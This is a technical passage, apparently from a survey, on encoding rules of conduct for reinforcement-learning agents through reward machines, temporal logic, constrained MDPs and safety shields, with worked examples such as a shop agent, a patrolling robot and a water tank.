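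In one experiment, a simulated running robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, the robot averaged nine laps with counterfactual experience and about six with options, over 20 runs. With options, it learned to reach each point at full speed and then overshot it. The standard algorithm alone was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation. Options worked better in a second task, where the robot had to pass four intermediate points to reach a distant one. It got there in under 90 steps with options, whereas with counterfactual experience it needed 120 in its better runs and was unreliable.

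Shaping helped Q-learning in both grid worlds, with or without counterfactual experience. In the fourth environment, the agent steers among moving balls and a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Shaping made every method worse there when the agent learned all the tasks together. Camacho and colleagues found a similar pattern over 30 runs per environment, with clear gains in the two grid worlds and none in the moving-ball environment.

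All of these tasks involve navigation and movement, and the experiments report rewards rather than counts of violations. They show that an agent learns a multi-stage task much faster when the learning program has access to the stages. They are only indirect evidence about prohibitions. In the office task, breaking a prohibition simply ended the episode without reward.

### Compiling formulas into reward machines

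Writing a machine by hand is easy for one rule and tedious for ten. Camacho and colleagues instead start from a list of pairs (r : φ), each with a reward and a formula. After every step, the agent receives the reward of each formula that the trace so far satisfies. In pure-past LTL, the shop's list is

(1 : resolved), (−1 : opened ∧ ¬O identified).

A program translates each formula into a DFA and then runs the DFAs in parallel. A state of the reward machine is a list with one state from each DFA, and the reward for a transition is the sum of the r's for the formulas whose DFAs are in an accepting state after it. The first formula needs a DFA with two states and the second needs one with three, so the machine has at most six states. In general, the maximum is the product of the numbers of states in the DFAs, so ten rules with three states each could require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 machine states.

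The procedure works for every language that translates into DFAs, including LTLf, pure-past LTL, LDLf, regular expressions and part of Golog, a logic-based language for programming agents. The same learning methods apply to all of them.

A designer can easily write the wrong pair, however, for example by trying to reward compliance with (1 : ¬opened W identified). The trace satisfies this formula at every step until the agent breaks the rule, so the agent earns 1 per step until then. With γ = 0.99, a conversation that never ends is worth 100, and the agent does best by never resolving the request. Camacho and colleagues avoided a related problem in their coffee task by adding a clause to the formula that prevents the agent from collecting the reward a second time by staying in the office.

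### Counting

A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can reward the same transition differently after different histories, but only if regular expressions can distinguish those histories. Reward machines therefore cannot express rules that require unlimited counting, such as the rule that an agent may never issue more refunds than a supervisor has approved.

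Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, extend reward machines with counters. A transition can depend on whether each counter is zero, and can add to or subtract from it. The refund rule then needs one state and one counter:

| Event | Counter | Change to the counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves a refund | Any value | +1 | 0 |
| Agent issues a refund | Above zero | −1 | 0 |
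| Agent issues a refund | Zero | None | −1 |

With two counters, such an automaton can in principle compute anything a computer can. But the counter values become part of the product MDP's state and can grow without limit, so Bester and colleagues cap episode length, which also caps the counters. With this cap, an ordinary reward machine could enforce the same rule using one state for each possible count, so the practical advantage of the counters is a smaller machine that is easier to write and check.

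In one of their tasks, the agent collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee per letter and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states however many letters there are. The equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum number of letters, and the researchers needed a program to generate it. In another task, the agent has to visit one symbol N times and later a different symbol N times. Across 40 trials, the counting automaton needed fewer training steps than reward machines. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, since one counting automaton covered every N, whereas each N needed its own reward machine and policy.

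### Reward machines compared with LTL

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, including Markovian rewards, reward machines and LTL. They treat an objective as a ranking of all policies in an environment, with ties allowed. A reward machine ranks policies by expected discounted return, and an LTL formula ranks them by the probability that the formula holds. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs and found that reward machines and LTL can each produce rankings that the other cannot.

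LTL can rank policies in ways that reward machines cannot. Suppose that at every step an agent either enters a forbidden room, which it can never leave, with probability α, or stays where it is. The formula G ¬forbidden holds with probability 1 if α = 0. If α is positive, however small, the agent eventually enters the room, and the formula holds with probability 0. LTL therefore ranks the policy with α = 0 first and all others equal last. No reward machine can produce this ranking, because its discounted return changes only gradually with α. If the agent earns 1 for each step outside the room and γ = 0.99, for example, the return is 100 for α = 0 and about 99.9 for α = 0.00001.

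Conversely, rewards can express some rankings that a single LTL formula cannot. Suppose an agent can do only A forever, B forever or C forever, and that A is better than B and B better than C. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produce this ranking. An LTL formula is either true or false of each run, so it sorts the three runs into at most two groups. A designer who wants to rank full compliance above a minor breach, and a minor breach above a serious one, faces the same problem. The weighted lists of Camacho and colleagues avoid it by attaching different rewards to several formulas, so that the total reward can take many levels.

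The forbidden-room example depends on runs that never end and on γ being less than 1. In a conversation that ends, a machine can output 1 at the end of a compliant run and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the expected return then equals the probability of compliance. For endless runs, rewards that reproduce a formula's ranking are harder to construct, and the next section describes how to do it. The comparison also covers only policies that choose actions from the environment state, whereas an agent in the product MDP sees the machine state too.

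Neither formalism can rank policies solely by whether they comply often enough. Suppose a company wants its agent to comply in at least 95% of runs and does not care about any improvement beyond that. Both formalisms give each run a value and rank policies by the average. If a compliant run is worth x and any other run is worth y, then a policy that complies in 95% of runs is worth 0.95x + 0.05y. This equals x, the value of perfect compliance, only if x = y, in which case compliance has no effect on a policy's value.

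### Graded rewards

When a formula can only be true or false, the agent often gets no signal until it has satisfied the whole formula. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) replace truth values with numbers from 0 to 1. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, and the other operators take minima and maxima, as they do in signal temporal logic. Their program turns a formula into a monitor with registers that store the running minima and maxima. After each step, the monitor outputs the current value of the formula multiplied by a weight.

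One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The proposition *balanced* has the value 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a lean of about 12 degrees. The formula G balanced has weight 4. If the worst lean so far is 3 degrees, the formula's value is 0.75 and the agent earns 3 per step. After a lean of 6 degrees, the agent can never earn more than 2 per step from this formula, even if it then holds the pole still.

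Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety formulas more strictly. Once the agent violates one, the monitor cancels all other rewards and outputs zero or a fixed penalty until the end of the run. The agent cannot make up for the violation by finishing the task, but it also has no incentive to limit the damage, because nothing it does afterwards changes its reward.

Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents in 12 standard environments, using true-or-false monitors, graded monitors or the environments' own reward functions. They measured task completion from 0 to 100%, averaged over the whole of training. Graded monitors did better than true-or-false ones in 11 environments. The largest difference was in Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed arm, where completion rose from 4.8% to 94.8%. The environments' own reward functions were the best of the three in nine environments. In three small worlds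 that DeepMind designed to test safe behaviour, grading added at most 1.6 percentage points. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in grid worlds a natural measure such as the distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can mislead the agent. Many rules of conduct offer even less to grade, because they depend on yes-or-no facts such as whether a lookup succeeded.

### Events that take time

The labels in the shop describe single steps, but some events take longer, such as following another car too closely for ten steps in a row. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines such events with formulas of signal temporal logic. A monitor computes bounds on each formula's robustness from the signal so far, and a label becomes true when a bound passes a threshold. The labelling function then depends on several steps of history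 rather than one transition, which keeps the reward machine small.

Their cart-pole experiment shows what such events are good for. The cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 in B. Some agents stopped at A and lived on the 2 per step. The researchers then added a second machine that ended the episode when the formula

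F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0)

held, where x is the cart's position. In words, at some point between steps 100 and 200 the cart begins a stay of 300 steps on the left. Without the second machine, some of the ten training runs stalled at a total reward of about 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000.

In another experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with a reward machine took 27 steps on average and agents without one took 926, over five training runs each. On a 7 × 7 grid there was no real difference. The baseline had neither a reward machine nor temporal logic, so the experiment does not show how much the logic contributed. An ordinary reward machine with the labels "has key" and "door open" might have done as well.

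### Machines written by language models or learned from data

Someone still has to write the machine or the formulas. In 2023, Bester and colleagues gave part of this job to ChatGPT. They told it in English that the agent had to pick up a single letter and hand it to someone, again without stepping on any decorations. ChatGPT produced a formal description of the permitted sequences of events, and the researchers derived the automaton from it. Agents then learned the task from the automaton in ten trials. This shows that the method works for one short task, but it gives no error rate, and current models are far more capable than the 2023 ChatGPT.

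Toro Icarte and colleagues note that programs can also learn reward machines from recorded data or demonstrations. Reward machines learned this way can miss rules of conduct. If no recorded run contains a premature opening, a program cannot learn from the data that opening early deserves a penalty.

However it was produced, a machine as small as the shop's is easy to inspect by reading its table and running it on traces for which the right rewards are clear. These traces need to include harmless behaviour as well as violations. The compliant run and the shortcut would reveal a missing fine for opening an order too early, but not an extra fine for answering a question about opening hours.

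## Training an agent to satisfy a formula or to stay within a cost limit

It is hard to know in advance how large a penalty a reward machine should give for breaking a rule. Two other approaches don't require choosing a penalty. The first makes the formula the objective, so the agent learns to satisfy it as often as possible. The second keeps the task reward and limits how often the agent may break the rule.

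### Maximising the probability of compliance

The satisfaction probability of a policy π is the probability that a run of π produces a trace t on which the formula φ holds, written Pr(t ⊨ φ). The formula now has to include the task, because an agent that does nothing never opens an order too early. For the shop it could be

(¬opened W identified) ∧ F resolved.

This objective does not let the agent trade the rule off against the task. A run in which the agent opens the order too early and then resolves the request counts as a failure, the same as a run in which it does nothing.

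For runs that end, giving the agent a single undiscounted reward for success trains it to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023) give this reward when the automaton enters an accepting state that it can never leave, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*.

The agent gets no signal before that reward, so Balakrishnan and colleagues add shaping based on its distance from the regions it still has to reach. In one test, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid had to reach a corner region within 15 steps, although its moves sometimes slipped sideways. Over five training runs, agents trained with the shaped reward reached a satisfaction probability of 1 sooner than those trained with the unshaped reward or either of two earlier methods. The shaping requires a spatial task, so it would not help with a customer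 lookup.

### Rewards for runs that never end

A patrolling robot that must return to its charging station again and again has to satisfy the formula G F *charging*. The product MDP combines a model of the building with a Büchi automaton for the formula, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states of the product infinitely often. No finite part of a run is enough to determine whether it does, so there is no point at which the agent can be rewarded for having satisfied the formula. Researchers instead use surrogate rewards, which are given for individual visits to accepting states and are meant to favour the same policies as the formula.

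The simplest surrogate gives a reward of 1 for each visit, with a constant discount factor. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) lists it among the flawed ones, and a small example shows why. On a short route, there is a 10% chance that a door locks at the start and the robot never reaches the station; otherwise, it passes the station at every step. On a long route, it always reaches the station, but passes it only at every tenth step. The short route satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 1. With γ = 0.99, the short route returns 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the long one about 10.5, so the robot learns the wrong route. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the short route still returns about nine times as much.

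Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a better surrogate by Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses two discount factors. A visit to an accepting state pays 1 − β and multiplies all later rewards by β. Every other step pays nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1. If γ were exactly 1, a run with infinitely many visits would return

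(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1,

however far apart the visits are. A run with only n visits would return 1 − βⁿ, which is small if β is close enough to 1. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the short route returns 0.9 and the long one about 0.99, so the robot now learns the right route.

Setting γ to 1 causes another problem, because the Bellman equation, on which learning algorithms rely, can then have more than one solution. The equation says that the value of a state equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In a loop without accepting states, it becomes v = 0 + 1 · v, which every number solves. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) shows that fixing the value of such loops at 0 is enough to leave only one solution.

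Another surrogate replaces the formula with the task of reaching a special goal state. Each time a run visits an accepting state, it jumps to the goal state with probability 1 − β. A run that would otherwise make n visits reaches the goal with probability 1 − βⁿ, the same value as before, and a run that would make infinitely many visits reaches it with probability 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) introduced this reduction, and with it the first method that learned such objectives without building a model of the environment.

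Hahn and colleagues also needed an automaton that could express formulas such as F G p ("from some point on, always p"), which deterministic Büchi automata cannot. They report that the usual replacement, the Rabin automaton, had caused difficulties in earlier work. They used limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead, which, as *PlatoLTL* (2026) explains, confine nondeterminism to a few special transitions. For F G p, the automaton waits in one state and may jump at any time to a second, accepting state, where it stays as long as p holds. If p fails after the jump, the run is rejected. In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action, so the agent learns when to take it.

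How close β has to be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose a robot can follow a loop that visits an accepting state at every step, but has a 0.0001 probability of falling into a pit at each step. The robot eventually falls in, so the loop's satisfaction probability is 0. Its surrogate value v satisfies v = (1 − β) + β(1 − 0.0001)v, which gives 0.99 for β = 0.99. The robot would therefore choose this loop over a policy that satisfies the formula 95% of the time. Correcting the ranking requires a β above about 0.998, and an even rarer fall would require a β even closer to 1. Alur and colleagues note that people simply pick a large default value. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, similarly criticises methods with optimality guarantees for giving users no way to choose the settings on which the guarantee depends.

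### Average reward

The average reward per step weights all steps equally, so it avoids discounting. For "eventually reach the goal", a machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached it. For "never enter the forbidden room", it can give a reward of 1 at every step until the agent enters. In both cases the long-run average equals the satisfaction probability. But Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels works for G F *charging* in every environment. Such a machine gives a lower average reward for charging rarely than for charging frequently, although both satisfy the formula. In some environments, a 99% chance of charging frequently will therefore score higher than a 100% chance of charging rarely.

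Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, solved the problem with reward machines that also read the environment's states and actions. Their construction starts from end components, which are sets of product states, with permitted actions, in which the agent can stay forever and still reach any state in the set from any other. A run that satisfies the formula almost surely ends up in an end component that meets the automaton's acceptance condition. Some of these components also contain loops that do not satisfy the formula, so rewarding the agent just for being in one would reward the wrong behaviour. Le and colleagues therefore fix one action per state so that following these actions forever satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent follows them and 0 otherwise. How often the agent visits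 the charging station no longer affects its reward, and a policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A longer construction removes even that requirement. The machine needs memory because events that happen only finitely often don't affect the long-run average reward. In Le and colleagues' example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. With a Markovian reward, a car that visits once and then stays in a loop gets the same average as a car that never leaves that loop. For a single visit to affect the average, the machine has to permanently change the rewards it gives afterwards.

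### What finitely many samples can guarantee

These translations define the best policy, but an agent must still find it by trial. Yang and colleagues proved that a PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is satisfied. In every environment, such an algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

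The main example uses two environments. Each has a start state g, a goal h and a trap q, and the agent can never leave h or q. The formula is F h.

| Environment | Action a₁ in g | Action a₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| First | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| Second | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

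Always choosing a₁ satisfies the formula with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. For every policy, the two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1, so no policy is near-optimal in both environments.

The agent can distinguish the environments only by seeing a transition out of g. In N tries, the chance of seeing one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.0001 and 1,000 tries, this is about 9.5%. In the remaining 90.5% of cases, the data look the same in both environments, and the agent has to guess. So in at least one of the environments, it finds a near-optimal policy with probability at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55%.

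More samples help if p is known. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

which for 95% confidence gives about 23,000 tries at p = 0.0001 and 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for all environments.

A fixed horizon removes the difficulty, because an event too rare to show up in training then has too little effect on the objective to matter. If only the first 50 steps count, the right action reaches h with a probability of only 0.5%, so the wrong one lowers that probability by at most half a percentage point, and either choice is good enough when ε = 1%.

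The proof extends the example to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has an infinite trace where, at any point, a different continuation could reverse the verdict. For F *disclosed*, this is the trace in which the agent never discloses that it is an AI. Yang and colleagues build two environments around this trace, in which a rare transition determines whether the reversal happens.

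They also tested existing algorithms, including those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. For the example above, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and allowed up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with 90% probability rose steeply as p fell.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties. Their argument relies on these properties not being robust. As with the forbidden room, a tiny change in a probability can make the difference between certain safety and certain failure, so a small estimation error can turn the best policy into the worst. Discounted returns do not have this problem, which is why PAC algorithms exist for them.

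### Ways round the theorem

Each way round gives up some part of the PAC guarantee or changes the objective:

| Approach | What the user gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | A PAC guarantee | Nothing after the horizon counts |
| A known bound on the smallest transition probability, or on how long the environment takes to settle | A PAC guarantee | Somebody has to know the bound |
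| Best effort | A policy and the best ε the algorithm can prove for it | The ε may be 1, which says nothing |
| Discounting | A PAC guarantee for the discounted objective | Distant events hardly count |
| Convergence in the limit | Eventually, the best policy | No known stopping point |

Discounting makes the guarantee easy to give for the same reason a horizon does. If reaching h gives a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, the right action has an expected discounted reward of only about 0.01, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a designer who cares whether the agent ever reaches h.

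The fixed horizon suits agents that handle one conversation at a time. If a conversation can have at most 50 steps, those steps determine whether it satisfies any given rule, so the theorem excludes none of these rules. The number of samples needed can still be enormous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it grows in proportion to SAH³/ε² when the learner keeps a table with S states and A actions over a horizon of H steps. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 32 billion, before constants and logarithmic factors. A language-model agent's state is its transcript, which makes S too large for such bounds to be useful. Developers of these agents have to rely on tests of the trained policy.

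Recent work has concentrated on the last row of the table. Le and colleagues showed that an agent can learn every LTL objective in the limit by solving a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works with the probabilities directly. In stage k, its algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k, sets both ε and δ to 1/2^k, and gathers enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption. With p = 0.0001, the assumption is true from stage 14 on.

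With probability 1, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies after some stage. It considers finitely many policies, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, any policy within ε of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities 1/2^k have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The result covers goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states", and every LTL objective reduces to such a goal in the product MDP.

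The user never learns which stage that is. In theory it can be very late. For an environment with three states, two actions and p = 0.0001, Palasamudram and colleagues' general lower bound on the gap would put it at about stage 178, although the real gap in the example above is 1. In practice, the policies settled at a median of stage 2 on nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each. In the benchmark the researchers discuss most closely, the proven bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would have had the right policy long before being able to tell.

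Most of these methods restart the environment many times. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, let the agent learn in one uninterrupted run, in environments where it can always get from any state to any other. A naive product of the environment and an automaton can destroy this property, because the automaton may enter a state it can never leave, so they construct reward machines that preserve it. In their experiments, the method converged reliably where earlier ones failed. It applies to absolute liveness rules, such as G F *charging*, which no finite beginning of a run can spoil. This excludes prohibitions, because an agent cannot undo a violation such as opening an order too early.

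### The rule as a limit on cost

Maximising the satisfaction probability puts no value on anything outside the formula, such as how quickly the agent resolves a request. A constrained MDP keeps the task reward and adds a cost c and a limit d. The agent solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. With several rules, each has its own cost and limit. A limit can express the 95% compliance target that neither a reward machine nor a formula could.

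The automaton determines the cost c in the product MDP, which is 1 on a transition into "violated" from any other state and 0 on every other transition. The automaton can never leave "violated", so a run has a total cost of 1 if the agent breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is therefore the probability of a violation, but only if the cost is undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 would count as only 0.37 of a violation, and the agent could lower its cost by breaking the rule later. A designer who wants to limit the number of premature openings, and not only the share of runs that contain one, can assign a cost of 1 to each premature opening.

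Suppose an agent has two policies and may break the rule in at most 5% of runs. The hasty policy earns an average reward of 10 and breaks the rule in 20% of runs, while the careful policy earns 6 and never breaks it. If the agent picks the hasty policy with probability w at the start of each run, and the careful policy otherwise, it breaks the rule in a fraction 0.2w of runs and earns an average of 10w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 4w. The limit means w can be at most 0.25, so the best mixture earns 7.

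### Finding the penalty during training

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the limit into a penalty and adjust the penalty during training. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ, called the multiplier, can be treated as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then tries to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0 (or any λ, if the cost equals the limit exactly), which leaves L equal to J_r(π). The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

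The order can also be reversed, with λ fixed first and the agent responding. The answer stays the same if the agent may randomise between policies and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. This order is convenient because, for a fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can handle. After each round of training, the program changes the multiplier in the direction that lowers L:

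λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent breaks the rule too often and falls while it stays below the limit.

In the example, L is 10 − 0.15λ for the hasty policy and 6 + 0.05λ for the careful one. Both equal 7 at λ = 20, which is also the reward of the best mixture. This value of the multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the limit. Raising the limit by one percentage point, to 6%, would let the agent use the hasty policy 30% of the time and increase its reward by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, to 7.2.

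With η = 10 and a start at λ = 0, the training runs as follows, if the agent always adopts the policy with the higher L and chooses the careful one in a tie:

| Round | λ before | Policy | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Hasty | 1.5 |
| 14 | 19.5 | Hasty | 21 |
| 15 | 21 | Careful | 20.5 |
| 16 | 20.5 | Careful | 20 |
| 17 | 20 | Careful | 19.5 |
| 18 | 19.5 | Hasty | 21 |

From round 15 on, three careful rounds alternate with one hasty round, so the agent uses the hasty policy a quarter of the time. The best mixture requires both policies, so the developer has to keep policies from several rounds and choose among them at random. A developer who instead stops after round 18 and deploys the current policy gets one that breaks the rule in 20% of runs.

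A fixed fine cannot produce the mixture either. The hasty policy scores higher when the fine is below 20, the careful policy scores higher when it is above 20, and the two tie at exactly 20. Yu's reward u − λv uses such a fine, with a fixed penalty for each forbidden call. It needs no multiplier updates, but it controls the share of runs with violations only indirectly, through the choice of λ.

### Average limits, limits on every run and limits during training

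A limit of 5% on the expected cost permits violations in 5% of runs. In a million conversations, that is 50,000 in which the agent may open an order without knowing who is asking. The limit also doesn't restrict which conversations contain the violations. If 5% of customers write at night, the agent can skip identification for all of them and stay within the limit. Separate costs and limits for each group of customers would prevent this, but only if the designer has thought of the groups.

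When a developer wants no violations of a rule at all, setting d = 0 achieves this in theory, because a cost that is never negative can have an average of 0 only if it is 0 in almost every run. The agent in the example must then use the careful policy and earns 6. Kazemi and colleagues get a similar result by ranking the objectives. Their agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the rule, then maximises the average reward among the policies that achieve that probability. Their method covers only absolute liveness rules, but the same ranking would select the careful policy in the example. Ranking also works when perfect compliance is impossible, while a limit of 0 would then rule out every policy.

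A limit above zero can also apply to every run. "Give at most three discretionary discounts per conversation" is stricter than "give at most three on average", which would allow thirty in one conversation and none in the next nine. To follow the stricter rule, the agent needs a count of the discounts it has already given. A small automaton can keep this count, as it can for capped refund approvals, and the constraint is then that the automaton never enters its "violated" state.

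The agent estimates its cost from samples, however strict the limit. If 1,000 test runs show no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs would usually pass such a test, for the same reason that 1,000 tries seldom revealed the right action in Yang and colleagues' example.

All of these limits apply to the finished policy. During training, the agent in the table used the hasty policy for 14 rounds in a row. If each round had 100 runs, it broke the rule about 280 times, while the limit would have allowed 70. A larger η would shorten this phase but make the multiplier swing more widely afterwards. The extra violations are harmless in a simulator, but not if the agent learns from real customers. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by restricting each update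 to policies whose predicted cost stays within the limit. The predictions are approximate, so small breaches still occur. Starting from the careful policy would also help. A developer who can't accept any violation during training has to block the forbidden actions.

### Constrained training of language models

Language-model developers applied the method to a problem that involves no automaton. Ordinary training from human feedback gives each answer a single score, which has to balance helpfulness against harm. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They used these comparisons to train a reward model and a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then trained the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit,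 adjusting the multiplier during training. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%.

The cost limit in Safe RLHF is looser than one based on an automaton. Harmless answers have negative costs, so several very harmless answers can offset a harmful one in the average cost. An automaton's cost is never below 0, so a compliant run cannot offset a violation. Safe RLHF also assigns a cost to each answer separately, so its costs cannot represent a rule about the order of an agent's steps.

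Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to whole sequences of actions in *SafeVLA*. Their vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot had to find, fetch and carry objects in simulated homes, and it incurred costs for unsafe events. Compared with the best earlier method, constrained training reduced the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised the task success rate by 3.85 percentage points. Unlike in the example with the hasty and careful policies, the limit did not reduce task performance. The cost of violations was still about a sixth of the earlier method's, so constrained training lowers the number of violations but does not rule them out.

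## Shields that block actions

A shield is a program between an agent and its environment that blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule or make a later breach unavoidable. It works during and after training, so the agent can learn without breaking the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning by adapting a technique that corrects other programs while they run.

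The identification rule needs only a simple shield that blocks "open order" while the automaton is in "waiting". The agent can always look up the customer or send a message instead, so no earlier action can force it to break the rule. Rules about physical systems are often harder to enforce, because an action can make a violation inevitable several steps before it happens.

### A robot that must get back to its charger

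Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five cells, with a charger in the cell at one end. The battery holds eight units of charge, and each move uses one. Reaching the charger refills the battery. The robot may wait at the charger, but anywhere else it has to move one cell at every step. The rule is G ¬stranded, where *stranded* means that the charge is 0 and the robot is not at the charger.

If the robot is at distance 2 with three units of battery left and moves away from the charger, it will be at distance 3 with two units. This breaks no rule, but the robot now needs three moves to reach the charger and can make only two. A program that checked only the next step would allow this move and the one after it, which might take the robot back to distance 2 with one unit. From there both moves empty the battery, so the program has no permitted action left. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni,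 in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same weakness in their earlier supervisor, which blocks only immediate violations.

To find the states from which the robot can always keep the rule, start with every state in which it is not stranded. Remove each state from which all available moves lead outside the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove. The table gives the round in which each state drops out:

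| Charge | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Round 3 |
| 4 or more | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The remaining states form the safe set, where the charge is at least the distance to the charger. The shield allows a move only if it ends in this set. A move away from the charger uses one unit of charge and adds one to the distance, so the robot may make it only if its charge is at least its distance plus two. At distance 2, it needs at least four units to move farther away.

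### Solving the safety game

In the corridor every move succeeds. Real environments are less predictable, so shield synthesis treats the environment as an opponent. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has five steps:

1. A program translates the safety formula into an automaton with a "violated" state.
2. The designer writes an abstraction of the environment. This is a second automaton, which reads labels and actions and accepts every sequence that the real environment can produce. It can omit everything that has no bearing on the rule, and it contains no probabilities.
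3. The program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks a label set ℓ, the agent picks an action a, and both automata move. The agent wins if the rule's automaton never enters "violated".
4. The program computes the set W of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. It uses the same elimination as above, but it removes a state as soon as the environment has one label set to which every reply leads outside the set.
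5. In game state g, after label set ℓ, the shield allows the actions {a : δ(g, ℓ, a) ∈ W}, where δ is the game's transition function.

The opponent makes the shield block more actions. Suppose the robot's wheels can slip, so that a move uses a unit of charge without moving the robot. If the abstraction allows one slip per trip, the robot needs at least one more unit than its distance from the charger until it has slipped. If the abstraction allows any number of slips, the opponent can make the robot slip until the battery is empty. The charger is then the only safe place, so the shield never lets the robot leave it.

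Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate shielding with a hot-water tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. Up to two litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They compute the shield by solving a game with 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add six litres and fill the tank. It also blocks closing the valve below four litres, since three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank.

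A shield built this way always allows at least one action, because every state in W has a winning reply to every label set. It also blocks only what it must. For each blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does next.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

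A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then replaces the choice if it is not allowed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides software for both. They note that a preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can restrict itself to the list, while a post-posed shield works with any algorithm but can bias what the agent learns. A post-posed shield also works on an agent that is already trained.

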